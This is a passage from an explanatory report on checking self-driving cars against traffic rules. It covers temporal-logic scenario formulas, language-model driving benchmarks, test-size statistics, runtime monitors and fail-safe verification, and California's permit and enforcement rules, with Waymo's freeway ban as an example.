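An examiner also needs to know which situations a test has included. The international standard ISO 34502 lists critical scenarios. For motorway traffic, it combines three kinds of road section, two things the ego vehicle may do (keep its lane or change it) and four things another vehicle may do (cut in, cut out, accelerate or decelerate), which makes 24 scenarios. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* translates all of them into STL.

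Every formula follows the same template. The two cars are at a safe distance for a short time, they are on the right kind of road section, each behaves in a certain way, and danger follows. "Danger" means that both RSS distances, lengthwise and sideways, are too small. In a slightly simplified form, the part that describes another car's dangerous cut-in is

not *same lane* and eventually ( *danger* and *same lane* and *other car ahead* ).

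Most of the traffic-rule formulas in earlier sections are conditions that must always hold. This one describes an event, so a program can search a log for stretches that satisfy it. The safe period at the start is essential because when the researchers left it out of their early versions, most formulas were trivially true for some recordings that began with the cars already too close.

The researchers tested seven of the formulas on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Formulas that followed the standard closely recognised 74.2% of the 32,398 cases in which danger arose between two cars. One weakness was that the standard defines "deceleration" by relative speed, so a car in front did not count as decelerating if it braked while still faster than the car behind. After the researchers added actual braking and acceleration, and included cars partly alongside each other, the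 formulas recognised 96.1%.

Both percentages depend on how the researchers define danger, and a different definition can give a very different count. They found 9,364 dangerous cut-ins, while Schneider and colleagues, whom they cite, had earlier found either 144 or 7,219 in the same recordings, depending on the measure of danger. The formulas also do not distinguish scenarios well, because many cases match both "acceleration" and "deceleration".

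Even rough recognition is useful to an examiner. If a car passes a long test and the log contains no dangerous cut-in, the pass is no evidence that it can handle one. Logs of ordinary traffic can also show how common each scenario is, which helps the examiner choose a fair sample.

### Theory tests for language models

British learners must pass a theory test before they can take the driving test. The theory test now has 50 multiple-choice questions and 14 video clips in which candidates must spot developing hazards, according to the AA's *theory test turns 30*. Researchers have set similar questions for language models, and developers now build some of these models into driving software.

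*Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compiled 26,000 questions from the official handbooks of every US state and Washington, DC. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 92% correctly, but it was given relevant handbook passages with the questions and had drafted the questions itself, before people checked them. On a harder set, its score fell to 79%. In tests with pictures, it identified about 94% of traffic signs but correctly answered only 50% to 60% of questions about who has priority at a junction, where guessing would score 25%.

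*Retrieval-Based Interleaved Visual Chain-of-Thought in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2025) used only theory-test questions that require looking at a picture. GPT-4o scored 60.7% and people averaged 71.7%. The official pass mark is 87.5%, but the selected questions tend to be the hardest in the test.

Studies from 2026 find similar weaknesses in newer models:

- **Combining rules.** In *DriveCombo* (2026), models did well on single rules and worse when several applied at once. At the hardest level, the best model answered 47% of the text-only questions correctly.
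- **Reading a junction.** In *OmniTraffic* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.4% on questions about traffic scenes, against 92.9% for ten people with no special expertise.
- **Choosing the right rule.** *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) gave models a rule from the right country's handbook that did not apply to the scene. On questions about regional rules, general-purpose models fell from about 60% to between 40% and 46%.

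Current models may well do better than these, but even a perfect score would be little evidence of driving ability. As Fisher and colleagues point out, software can memorise the answers, and the multiple-choice questions don't test timing or control of a vehicle.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested driving directly by having four general-purpose models drive a Toyota Corolla at low speed round a 127-metre course of cones in a car park. Each model received camera images, set the steering and speed, and had up to three attempts. The car could keep moving while the model was processing. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt after almost five minutes. Ramabadran and colleagues note that a sixteen-year-old could do it in well under a minute. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 never got past the first corner.

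Two of the models correctly explained what they had done wrong but then drove much as before. They could describe good driving without being able to do it, though this isn't evidence against software built for driving.

### How many scenarios are enough?

No library of scenarios can be complete, because the number of combinations grows as quickly as in model checking. Labzhaniia and colleagues add that a scenario records only one sequence of events, although the same starting scene could develop in many ways.

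A search like LawBreaker's is a good way to find faults, but an examiner can't use it to work out how often they would occur in traffic, because it targets scenarios likely to cause them. To estimate a failure rate, the examiner has to draw scenarios at random, each about as often as the car would meet it on the road.

The rule of about 3 in *n* for missed pedestrians works here too, and it comes from a short calculation. If the car fails a randomly drawn scenario with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent scenarios in a row is

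*(1 − p)ⁿ*.

If *p* is one in 1,000 and *n* is 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A car that fails at least this often is unlikely to get through 3,000 scenarios without a failure. If a car does get through, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 1,000.

That is not a demanding standard. If 1,000 cars each met 100 such scenarios a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 100 failures a day. To support a claimed rate of one in a million, the examiner would need about three million scenarios without a failure. If each took a minute, 1,000 computers could run them in about two days.

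Requiring a perfect record also fails many good cars. A car that fails one scenario in 10,000, ten times better than the standard, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000. If the examiner instead ran about 4,750 scenarios and allowed one failure, a pass would support an equally strong claim about the failure rate, and this car's chance of failing the examination would drop to 8%.

All these figures apply only to the kinds of scene that the program can generate.

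### Public, hidden and random tests

A fixed public test gives every company the same scenarios, and anyone can repeat the results and check whether the pass criteria make sense. But developers can adjust their software until it passes exactly those scenarios. The calculation above no longer applies in that case, because the scenarios are not a random sample of what the finished software will meet.

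Keeping the scenarios secret helps at first, but a company that fails will reasonably want to know why. Each explanation reveals a scenario that its engineers can then fix the car to handle, so after enough attempts the hidden test is effectively public.

It would be better to publish the formulas, the thresholds and the scene generator, and to draw new scenes for each examination. Companies could practise as much as they liked, and the best way to prepare would be to make the car drive well across the whole range of scenes the generator can produce. The generator would need regular additions, because developers could still learn to exploit whatever it leaves out.

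Even then, retakes need limits. A car that fails one scenario in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row. If its maker could submit the same unchanged car 20 times, it would have a 64% chance of passing at least once. An authority that used such a test for official approval would therefore have to count every attempt, including failures.

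## How are the rules checked while the car is driving?

A car that has passed thousands of simulated scenes will still meet situations that no scene generator produced. A runtime monitor checks the formulas against those situations as they happen. It only has to check the junction in front of the car, while a model checker has to cover every junction the car might reach.

A monitor also keeps the traffic rules together. In *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues object that developers usually leave the rules implicit and scattered across the driving software. They want the rules stated explicitly in one place, with formal methods to ensure that the car obeys them.

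### From sensor readings to a verdict

A monitor repeats the same short calculation, often ten times a second or more:

1. It reads the latest data, such as the car's position and speed, the positions and speeds of other road users, the state of the traffic lights, and the map.
2. It works out which predicates are true, for instance whether there is a vehicle ahead in the same lane.
3. It combines them as the formula prescribes, using stored values where the rule refers to the past.
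4. It outputs a verdict on each rule: kept, broken or not yet decided.

"Not yet decided" is common because many rules concern a stretch of time. If a car must return to its lane within five seconds of passing another, the monitor can't report a violation after only two. It can detect a breach of a duty *always* to keep a safe distance as soon as it happens, but can't confirm that the car has kept the duty until the journey ends. If the duty is to do something *eventually*, the monitor can confirm compliance as soon as the car does it, but can't establish a breach until the journey ends. A rule against undue hesitation therefore needs a time limit so that the monitor can detect violations during the journey.

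Rules about the past are easier to check. When a car enters a junction with a stop sign, everything the formula refers to has already happened, so the monitor can give a verdict immediately. It only needs to store how long the car has been standing at the line and whether that time has reached one second, not a recording of the whole journey. If the monitor erases this record after checking it, a proper stop at one sign can't also count for the next, as it could under the formula with an unlimited "once".

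### Reporting a violation and predicting one

Suppose that the ego vehicle is travelling at 27 m/s behind a car doing 23 m/s. With the more cautious parameters from the earlier RSS example, the required gap is again about 79 metres. A monitor takes a reading every second, and the predictive version also forecasts the gap two seconds ahead:

| Time | Gap | Robustness | Plain monitor | Predictive monitor |
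|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 85 m | 6 | Not broken so far | Warning: 77 m expected at 2 s |
| 1 s | 81 m | 2 | Not broken so far | Warning: 73 m expected at 3 s |
| 2 s | 77 m | −2 | Broken | Broken |

The gap falls below 79 metres after a second and a half, so the plain monitor reports the violation half a second late. Ten readings a second would almost remove that delay, but the report would still come after the violation. The predictive monitor multiplies the closing speed of 4 m/s by its look-ahead time and warns at the first reading, a second and a half before the rule is broken. If it had to calculate the closing speed from two gap readings, it could warn only at the second.

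An early warning is valuable here because a very small correction is then enough to prevent a violation. At these speeds, each 1 m/s that the ego vehicle loses shortens the required gap by about 7.5 metres. Easing off the accelerator slightly, so that the car slows at just over 0.5 m/s², makes the required gap shrink as fast as the actual one. Once the gap is too small, RSS requires braking at 4 m/s² or more.

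The forecast assumes that both cars hold their speed. If the planner was already about to slow down, the warning is a false alarm, and a longer look-ahead produces more false alarms. A more thorough method calculates all the states the car could reach within the look-ahead time and checks whether any is unsafe. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) does this for cars near pedestrians, using estimates of the pedestrians' intentions.

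### Recording what the car did

Engineers can use a monitor's verdicts to record violations, or to correct or block the car's plan. Recording interferes least with the driving. In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a monitor mainly to record violations, so that government and developers would have reliable data about compliance. They found 25 articles on driving motor vehicles in the Chinese traffic regulations and encoded six representative ones in metric temporal logic (MTL).

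Each formula pairs a trigger, such as being on a motorway with a vehicle ahead in the same lane, with a judgement that must then hold. The monitor evaluates a judgement only while its trigger holds, which saves computing time. This also makes the statistics less misleading than those in the German stop-sign study, where cars that never passed a stop sign were counted as obeying the rule.

Yu and colleagues ran the monitor on drone recordings of human drivers. The recordings contain almost 54,000 vehicle tracks from congested Chinese motorways and about 31,000 tracks of road users at junctions in four cities.

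| Rule | Cases in which it applied | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Keep within the speed limits, including the minimum | 18,953 | 95.1% |
| Below 100 km/h, stay at least 50 m behind the vehicle ahead | 18,261 | 84.5% |
| Do not impede others when changing lane | 3,729 | 19.3% |
| Obey traffic lights | 12,994 | 9.9% |
| Do not drive along a lane line | 4,181 | 4.0% |
| Do not interfere with oncoming traffic when turning left | 5,467 | 1.8% |

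Yu and colleagues attribute the first figure to congestion, not speeding. Where a motorway has two lanes in each direction, the law sets a minimum of 100 km/h for the left lane unless a sign sets a different limit, and few drivers could go that fast in the traffic. One car in the recordings was doing 55.5 km/h, less than 20 metres behind the car ahead. At that speed, the legal gap of 50 metres takes more than three seconds to cover, and in heavy traffic another car would soon move into it. The monitor applied the text of the law correctly, but the offences it listed were ones that no police officer would pursue.

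Yu and colleagues used the recordings to set the thresholds that vague rules needed. For example, the ban on driving along a lane line can't apply to a car changing lanes. In about 99% of lane changes, the car left the line within six seconds of first touching it, so the monitor allows six seconds. Until then its verdict has to be "not yet decided", because a car straddling the line looks just like one crossing it slowly.

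To decide what counts as "impede" and "interfere", Yu and colleagues asked whether there was a danger of collision and whether the other driver had to react, for instance by braking at more than 0.7 m/s². Their resulting rule for lane changes requires a gap of 13.6 metres to the vehicle behind in the new lane, plus 3.4 metres for every 1 m/s by which that vehicle is faster. On the recordings, this threshold wrongly flagged 160 acceptable lane changes, a false-positive rate of 24%, and missed eight bad ones. The threshold for left turns had a false-positive rate of only 6% but missed 42 bad turns. Yu and colleagues say that a monitor meant for enforcement should avoid false positives, so the 24% rate seems inconsistent with their aim.

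They also installed the monitor in a self-driving lorry and staged three violations on a test road. In one, the lorry caught up with a slower car. The monitor reported a violation when the gap shrank to 50 metres and withdrew it nine seconds later, when the lorry changed lanes. In another, the lorry began to straddle a line at 30 seconds and the monitor reported the violation at 36 seconds. Each calculation took about 1.3 milliseconds. The test shows that the monitor runs fast enough for use in a moving vehicle, but three staged events are little evidence of its accuracy in ordinary traffic.

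### Correcting the planned path

A planner constantly produces a path for the next few seconds, so a monitor can also check what the car is about to do. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) checks these plans against the formulas from LawBreaker, the same team's earlier testing tool, and changes a plan if it comes too close to a violation.

In their example, a car is 44 metres from a stop line and travelling at 7 m/s. The forecast is that the light will turn yellow and then red. The car plans to slow down, but eight seconds from now it would be 75 centimetres past the line with the light at red. REDriver deals with this in four steps:

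1. It calculates the robustness of the plan up to each moment. At two-second intervals the values are 42, 28.7, 17.2 and 6.2, which is the distance to the line minus a margin of two metres.
2. It finds the first moment at which the value is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10, this is six seconds ahead.
3. It calculates how much the robustness would change if each quantity in the plan changed slightly. Here the distance to the line has by far the most influence.
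4. It moves the car's planned position at that moment back by 7.7 metres and sends the new plan to the component that steers and brakes.

This repair is crude. In the example, it leaves the planned position at eight seconds unchanged, beyond the line. To follow the new plan exactly, the car would have to crawl for two seconds and then cover almost 17 metres in the next two, which is faster than it is travelling now. REDriver treats the planner as a black box and doesn't check whether the car can physically drive the corrected plan. The method relies on the planner continually replacing its plan, so that REDriver can correct each new version.

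Even so, it worked well in simulation. Sun and colleagues replayed scenes in which Baidu's Apollo software was known to break traffic-light rules, 100 times each. These are the numbers of runs in which Apollo 7.0 complied:

| Scene | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 73 | 99 | 81 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 26 | 95 | 24 |
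| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 50 | 39 |

With a threshold of zero, REDriver acts only when the plan already breaks the rule, which is sometimes too late. A high threshold makes it interfere too much. Many lawful plans have a robustness of exactly 1, so at a threshold of 1.2 REDriver altered plans that needed no repair. At the T-junction, it altered 52% of all plans with that threshold, compared with 8% with a threshold of 0.7.

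The checks took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12 milliseconds, which is a negligible delay for a car. The average change to a plan was less than a metre.

The large gains at the first two junctions should be interpreted cautiously. Apollo failed there mostly because it hesitated at a green light, and the LawBreaker formula requires a car to go on green. REDriver therefore improved the score by making a hesitant car enter the junction. That is more dangerous than making a car stop, particularly since Sun and colleagues assume that the sensor data is accurate. At the T-junction, traffic was heavy and Apollo often issued an emergency stop, which overrides any plan, including one REDriver has corrected. This kept the score down, but an emergency stop should surely take priority.

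### Blocking a plan until it is proved safe

Correction reduces violations but does not rule them out. A stricter design sends a plan to the steering and brakes only after a program has proved it safe. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for what they call legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

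The proof uses reachability analysis, which calculates every position that each road user could reach. For example, if a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and could brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², it will be between 6 and 11 metres further on after one second, and between 6 and 39 metres further on after three. A plan is safe if it never puts the ego vehicle where another road user could be at the same time.

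As the example shows, the areas grow fast. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, point out that reachability analysis alone may therefore reject many plans and leave the car without any safe path. Their solution is to prove only the beginning of the plan and to add a way out:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
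2. The verifier calculates everything they could lawfully do instead.
3. It finds the last point on the path from which the car could still avoid every possible collision.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. If this succeeds, the car may start along the path. Before it reaches the last safe point, the verifier tries to approve a new plan in the same way. If it can't, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre it already has.

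The reasoning resembles the invariant in the braking proof. A car that has a safe way out at the start of a cycle still has one at the end, so it always has one. The fail-safe manoeuvre can end in a standstill or, on a motorway, with the car following the vehicle in front under a cruise control proved safe.

Because the verifier checks every plan, nobody has to trust the planner. Pek and Althoff tested the method on a BMW 7 Series, sometimes with random steering and acceleration commands instead of sensible plans. Pek and colleagues used city scenes recorded in real traffic and a planner that did not account for other road users, and the car still executed only safe paths.

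Pek and Althoff's guarantee assumes that other people obey traffic law, a limit similar to the one they criticise in RSS, which assumes that other people follow common-sense rules. They do, however, widen the forecast for a road user who has already misbehaved. They also say that if there is a collision, they can prove that somebody else broke the rules, but this is true only if the car detected everyone correctly.

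### Checking a language model's decisions

If a planner's decisions are checked before the car acts on them, the planner doesn't have to be trusted and could even be a large language model. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) gives a model a description of the traffic scene in words and has the model produce three driving decisions, ranked from best to worst. Each decision combines a change of speed with a choice of lane, such as "decelerate" and "follow the lane". SANDRA translates the decisions into temporal logic and checks them in order. For each one, it calculates all the movements open to the car that match the decision, and removes those that enter space where another road user might be. If no movement is left at some moment within the next few seconds, it rejects the decision and tries the next. If all three fail, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

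In one scene, the car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s, and the user had told GPT-4o to drive faster. Its first choice was to accelerate and move to the right lane. This failed because the vehicle ahead left no free space for it after 2.4 seconds. The second choice, to move right at the same speed, also failed, but the third, to slow down in the same lane, passed.

When Lin and colleagues added three German traffic rules to the check, the third choice failed as well. The car was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another of the rules forbids without good reason. The car therefore stopped under the fail-safe plan, which counts as a good reason in the formula.

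In 800 recorded city scenes, at least one of GPT-4o's three suggestions was safe 99.8% of the time, assuming the other vehicles moved as they had in the recording. Checking took 0.033 seconds on average. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds, which is far too long in traffic, and a small model running on the local computer took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 possible decisions was faster than waiting for either model, so the language model is worth including only if it chooses among the safe options better than a simple rule would. The safety results do not show that it does.

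### What the monitor cannot see

Suppose road works have reduced the speed limit from 100 to 60 km/h, but the car's cameras miss the temporary sign and the map still lists the limit as 100. The planner sets the speed to 95. The monitor compares this with 100 and records that the car is 5 km/h under the limit, so the journey record shows no violation. This kind of monitor can detect when the planner acts badly on the information it has, but not when that information is wrong.

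All the systems above have this weakness. Yu and colleagues' monitor gets its data from the lorry's own driving software and maps. Sun and colleagues assume accurate sensors, and Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. Althoff and colleagues state that a car's compliance with traffic rules can be fully controlled unless other road users break the rules. This statement is too strong, because nobody else broke a rule at the road works.

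One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors and recognition software. As with Mobileye's separate sensing systems, the benefit depends on the car's perception and the monitor's failing independently. A parked lorry in front of the sign would hide it from both, and two networks trained on similar pictures may fail on the same unusual sign. None of these experiments gave the monitor its own sensors, so they provide no evidence about how much this would help.

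Koschi and Althoff deal more directly with road users hidden behind buildings or parked vehicles. They add "phantom" road users to the forecast wherever somebody might be out of sight, and calculate where those could go. In their tests with a BMW 7 Series, a path counted as safe only if it also avoided every phantom. A car turning left across traffic would therefore wait if an oncoming vehicle might be hidden from it. This works for areas the car has identified as hidden, but it doesn't help when the network fails to recognise a cyclist in plain view.

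A monitor can also allow for unreliable data. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a logic in which a rule has to hold with at least a stated probability. Suppose measurements of the gap have a typical error (standard deviation) of two metres. At the second reading in the earlier trace, the measured gap of 81 metres satisfied the rule, but there was a 16% chance that the true gap was below the required 79. A monitor that required 99% certainty would need a measured gap of almost 84 metres, so it would have reported a failure at that reading.

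Another logic in their survey checks the perception software for consistency. Under one of its formulas, software that is more than 70% confident that an object is a cyclist must remain at least 60% confident for the next five frames. If the software keeps reclassifying a cyclist as something else, it breaks this rule, and the monitor can detect that without identifying the object itself. Both methods deal with noisy or unstable data. They don't address the missed road-works sign, because the software never registered it.

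Somebody may find such errors only afterwards, by comparing the drive with better information. Luckcuck mentions a proposal for an "ethical black box" that records an autonomous system's sensor input and internal state, so that investigators can check its decisions after a failure. For the road works, they could look at the images again or compare the car's speed with the highway authority's list of temporary limits. The box has to store the images themselves, because a list of the objects the car detected would also leave out whatever it missed. Drone recordings, which the monitor in the Chinese study used, could be another source because they don't depend on any car's perception. Later checks can show how often a record with no violations is wrong, although they can't prevent the violations.

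### Do constant vetoes make a car timid?

A monitor that blocks plans could make a car brake so often that it becomes a nuisance or a danger. Lin and colleagues' simulations provide some figures. They compared SANDRA with DiLu, a language-model driver without a formal check, on a simulated motorway. Each version drove 30 short runs in each traffic setting. These are the results for the densest traffic, with distances only from runs that the car completed:

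| Version | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Time steps with fail-safe braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu, no formal check | 53% | 95 m | None |
| SANDRA, others do what is most likely | 73% | 94 m | 7% |
| SANDRA, others may do anything possible | 100% | 89 m | 7% |
| The same, plus three traffic rules | 100% | 70 m | 27% |

Protection against collisions reduced the distance travelled by only about 6%, which seems a good trade-off. Adding the traffic rules reduced it by another fifth and prevented no further collisions, though the car did keep a safe distance for more of the time. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the car already too close to the one in front, so it had to brake hard at once to comply. The total reduction of 27% is therefore probably larger than it would be for a car that had been following the rules all along.

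In the lightest traffic, the version of SANDRA that allowed for any possible movement, without traffic rules in its check, got almost as far on average as the unchecked driver. But it kept the rule against abrupt braking for an average of only 16 of the 30 time steps, compared with 24 for the unchecked driver, so the ride would have been unpleasant.

The Munich researchers are more optimistic about fail-safe planning. Pek and Althoff analysed dense urban traffic and report that the method does not make a car overly conservative. Tech Briefs quotes Althoff as saying that simulations based on drives through Munich showed no loss of driving performance. These claims come from the developers, but they are plausible because the method steps in at the last possible moment. By then, most vague threats have disappeared and the planner has found a new path.

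If the monitor waits until the last moment, the car also has to brake hard, which can endanger whoever is behind. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 m/s with a human driver 43 metres behind it, the average gap mentioned earlier. She takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the self-driving car makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², she needs a gap of about 64 metres to avoid a crash, so she runs into it. If it brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the gap shrinks by less than 14 metres and she doesn't hit it. Under RSS she would be responsible for the crash, but if the emergency stop was a false alarm, the crash would not have happened without the monitor.

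This is a good reason to reserve vetoes for collisions and to handle other rules more gently. When a car is drifting towards too small a gap, a monitor like the one in the trace can trigger a slight slowdown several seconds in advance. If the car spends seven seconds on a lane line with nobody nearby, recording it is enough. Collision checks could also start slowing the car before the last safe moment. That would cause more interventions, including more unnecessary ones, but unnecessary light braking is far less dangerous than an unnecessary emergency stop.

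## How does a driverless car get and lose its legal permission to drive?

Authorities in California, Britain and the European Union rely mainly on documents, tests and promises from a company when they permit it to run driverless cars, and later on reports of what its cars have done. None of them makes permission depend on a runtime monitor's verdicts or on a mathematical proof. California is the most informative example because three companies have lost some or all of their permission there.

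### Earning a permit in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to companies, not to individual cars. The state approved stricter rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a sequence of three permits:

| Permit | What it allows | Test miles needed first, cars | Heavy lorries |
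|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Tests with a person ready to take over | None | None |
| Driverless testing | Tests with nobody in the driver's seat | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Deployment | Service outside a test programme | 50,000 more | 500,000 more |

A driverless car needs at least 100,000 test miles before it enters commercial service, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. That is far more driving than a learner does in a 40-minute test, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. If the car drove 100,000 miles without a serious crash, we could be 95% confident only that such crashes happen less than once in about 33,000 miles, because the upper limit on the crash rate after *n* crash-free miles is about 3/*n*. Mobileye estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident in about 30 million miles.

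The regulations don't require the test miles to be free of failures, but the company has to report collisions, hard braking and, for driverless cars, the times when a car got stuck in traffic. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, defines hard braking as slowing at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and losing at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. An engineer could turn this definition into an STL formula almost word for word. However, a reported event isn't necessarily a fault, because braking hard can be the right response, for example when a child is in the way.

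Most of the application consists of a safety case and a long list of certifications. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety case must cover hardware and software faults, the safety of the intended behaviour, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. The department may ask outside experts to help review it. A company could include a proof about its planner or the results of a formal simulation test, but the regulations require neither.

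In the certification closest to a driving test, the company must certify that it has designed the ADS to comply with the state's Vehicle Code and local ordinances, except where a departure is necessary to make people safer. This exception resembles the principles layer that Fisher and colleagues describe, but the regulations let the company decide how the car recognises such a case. The certification also covers what the ADS was designed to do, which may differ from what it does. Zenuity's engineers presumably designed their lane-change module to move to the side it had indicated, but a model checker found that it could do the opposite.

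The company must also name the ODD and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it, which fills the gap left by the Nevada test of 2012. To extend the permit to a new type of road or a new area, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, it must submit an updated safety case and, for an ordinary car, complete another 25,000 test miles. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* describes one such extension in November 2025. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had until then operated mainly in the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles.

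New driving software is not on the list of changes that need approval. A company can replace the planner overnight and keep its permit, as long as the car stays on the same roads under the same conditions. A person's driving also changes after the test, but rarely all at once. Any proof or simulation result in the safety case would apply only to the software version the engineers had checked.

The DMV grants the permit if the paperwork is complete and the company's testing convinces it that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". The regulations don't define this phrase, according to Inside Global Tech. The permit has no expiry date. To charge fares, the company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), which sets its own conditions for passenger services.

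### A notice instead of a fine

Until recently, Californian police had no ready way to report a driverless car's traffic offence to the licensing authority. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an apparent violation has been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. The process works like this:

1. The officer addresses the notice to the manufacturer and leaves it with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends copies to the manufacturer and the DMV within 72 hours.
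2. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer thought the driving put people at risk and marked the notice for priority review, the limit is 24 hours.
3. The DMV can demand data about the incident and an account of what the company has done about it.
4. If the department concludes that the cars pose an unreasonable risk or that the company has broken the regulations, it can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit.

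The regulation sets no fine for the notice, although newspapers often call it a ticket. It also sets no number of notices at which a company would lose its permit, whereas a Californian who collects four penalty points in a year can lose their licence. The most definite sanction is for manufacturers that fail to submit a notice on time. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that this alone may lead to restriction, suspension or revocation.

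Koopman argues in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that what happens afterwards is what matters. Waymo's parking record supports him. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, the company received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. It had to pay almost a million dollars in fines, yet the number of tickets per day nearly doubled. Its fleet was also growing, so the cars may not have parked any worse, but the fines didn't solve the problem.

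The data that the DMV can demand may be more useful than a fine. It includes distances and relative speeds, steering and braking commands, and camera footage showing which objects the software was tracking. This is close to the trace needed to evaluate an STL formula. An examiner could use it to calculate by how much the car broke a rule, and the footage would help show whether the planner or the perception software was at fault. The regulation doesn't require this analysis.

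### Restriction, suspension and revocation

Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it had to either stop a service entirely or ask the company to make changes voluntarily. It can now also reduce the fleet, bar the cars from certain roads, areas, weather or hours, or require a person in the car. Many of these restrictions shrink the ODD, much as a person's licence may limit them to automatic cars.

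The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice. It can act at once in several cases, including when a company has misrepresented safety information, when its cars have an open federal recall for their driving software, or when they pose an "imminent hazard". The company can then ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or one of its own staff conducts the hearing.

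Article 3.8 does not specify how many incidents, or what kind, make a hazard imminent. It also contains a drafting error. One clause lets the department restrict a *deployment* permit immediately if the company's *testing* poses an imminent hazard. A program that applied this clause literally would not act against a hazardous taxi service. Another clause covers deployment, so the error probably makes no practical difference.

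To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has corrected the deficiencies, and the department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The regulations require no new driving test and set no standard for the data.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones on Californian freeways. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger's video from that month in which a car sped through construction cones and past police officers.

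Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles to correct their software (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). In its June report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency responsible for vehicle safety, Waymo described more than a dozen cases of its vehicles entering closed work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Accounts differ on whether the company stopped the rides by choice. Barmann calls the suspension voluntary, but the DMV later referred to a "prior restriction". Both could be true if the DMV formalised a pause that Waymo had already begun.

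The cars began returning to freeways at the end of July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). Waymo said it had improved the software's performance around freeway construction zones. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

Another incident followed on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, almost certainly on 6 November. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow and hold back traffic so that workers can clear the road ahead. A Waymo car tried to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) takes the 6 November date from the DMV. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, gives the same date and adds that the patrol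 confirmed the sequence of events. Maxwell gives Tuesday 10 November, which is when a television station shared the video.

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order restricts both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit. The DMV said the cars were an imminent hazard to public safety because they had repeatedly entered work zones with people and equipment in them. A spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, that a traffic break had also contributed to the decision.

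The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company said the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It continued to run its service on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

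The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. According to Popa, the company must provide enough evidence that its cars detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. When the order became public, the department had not set a date for a decision.

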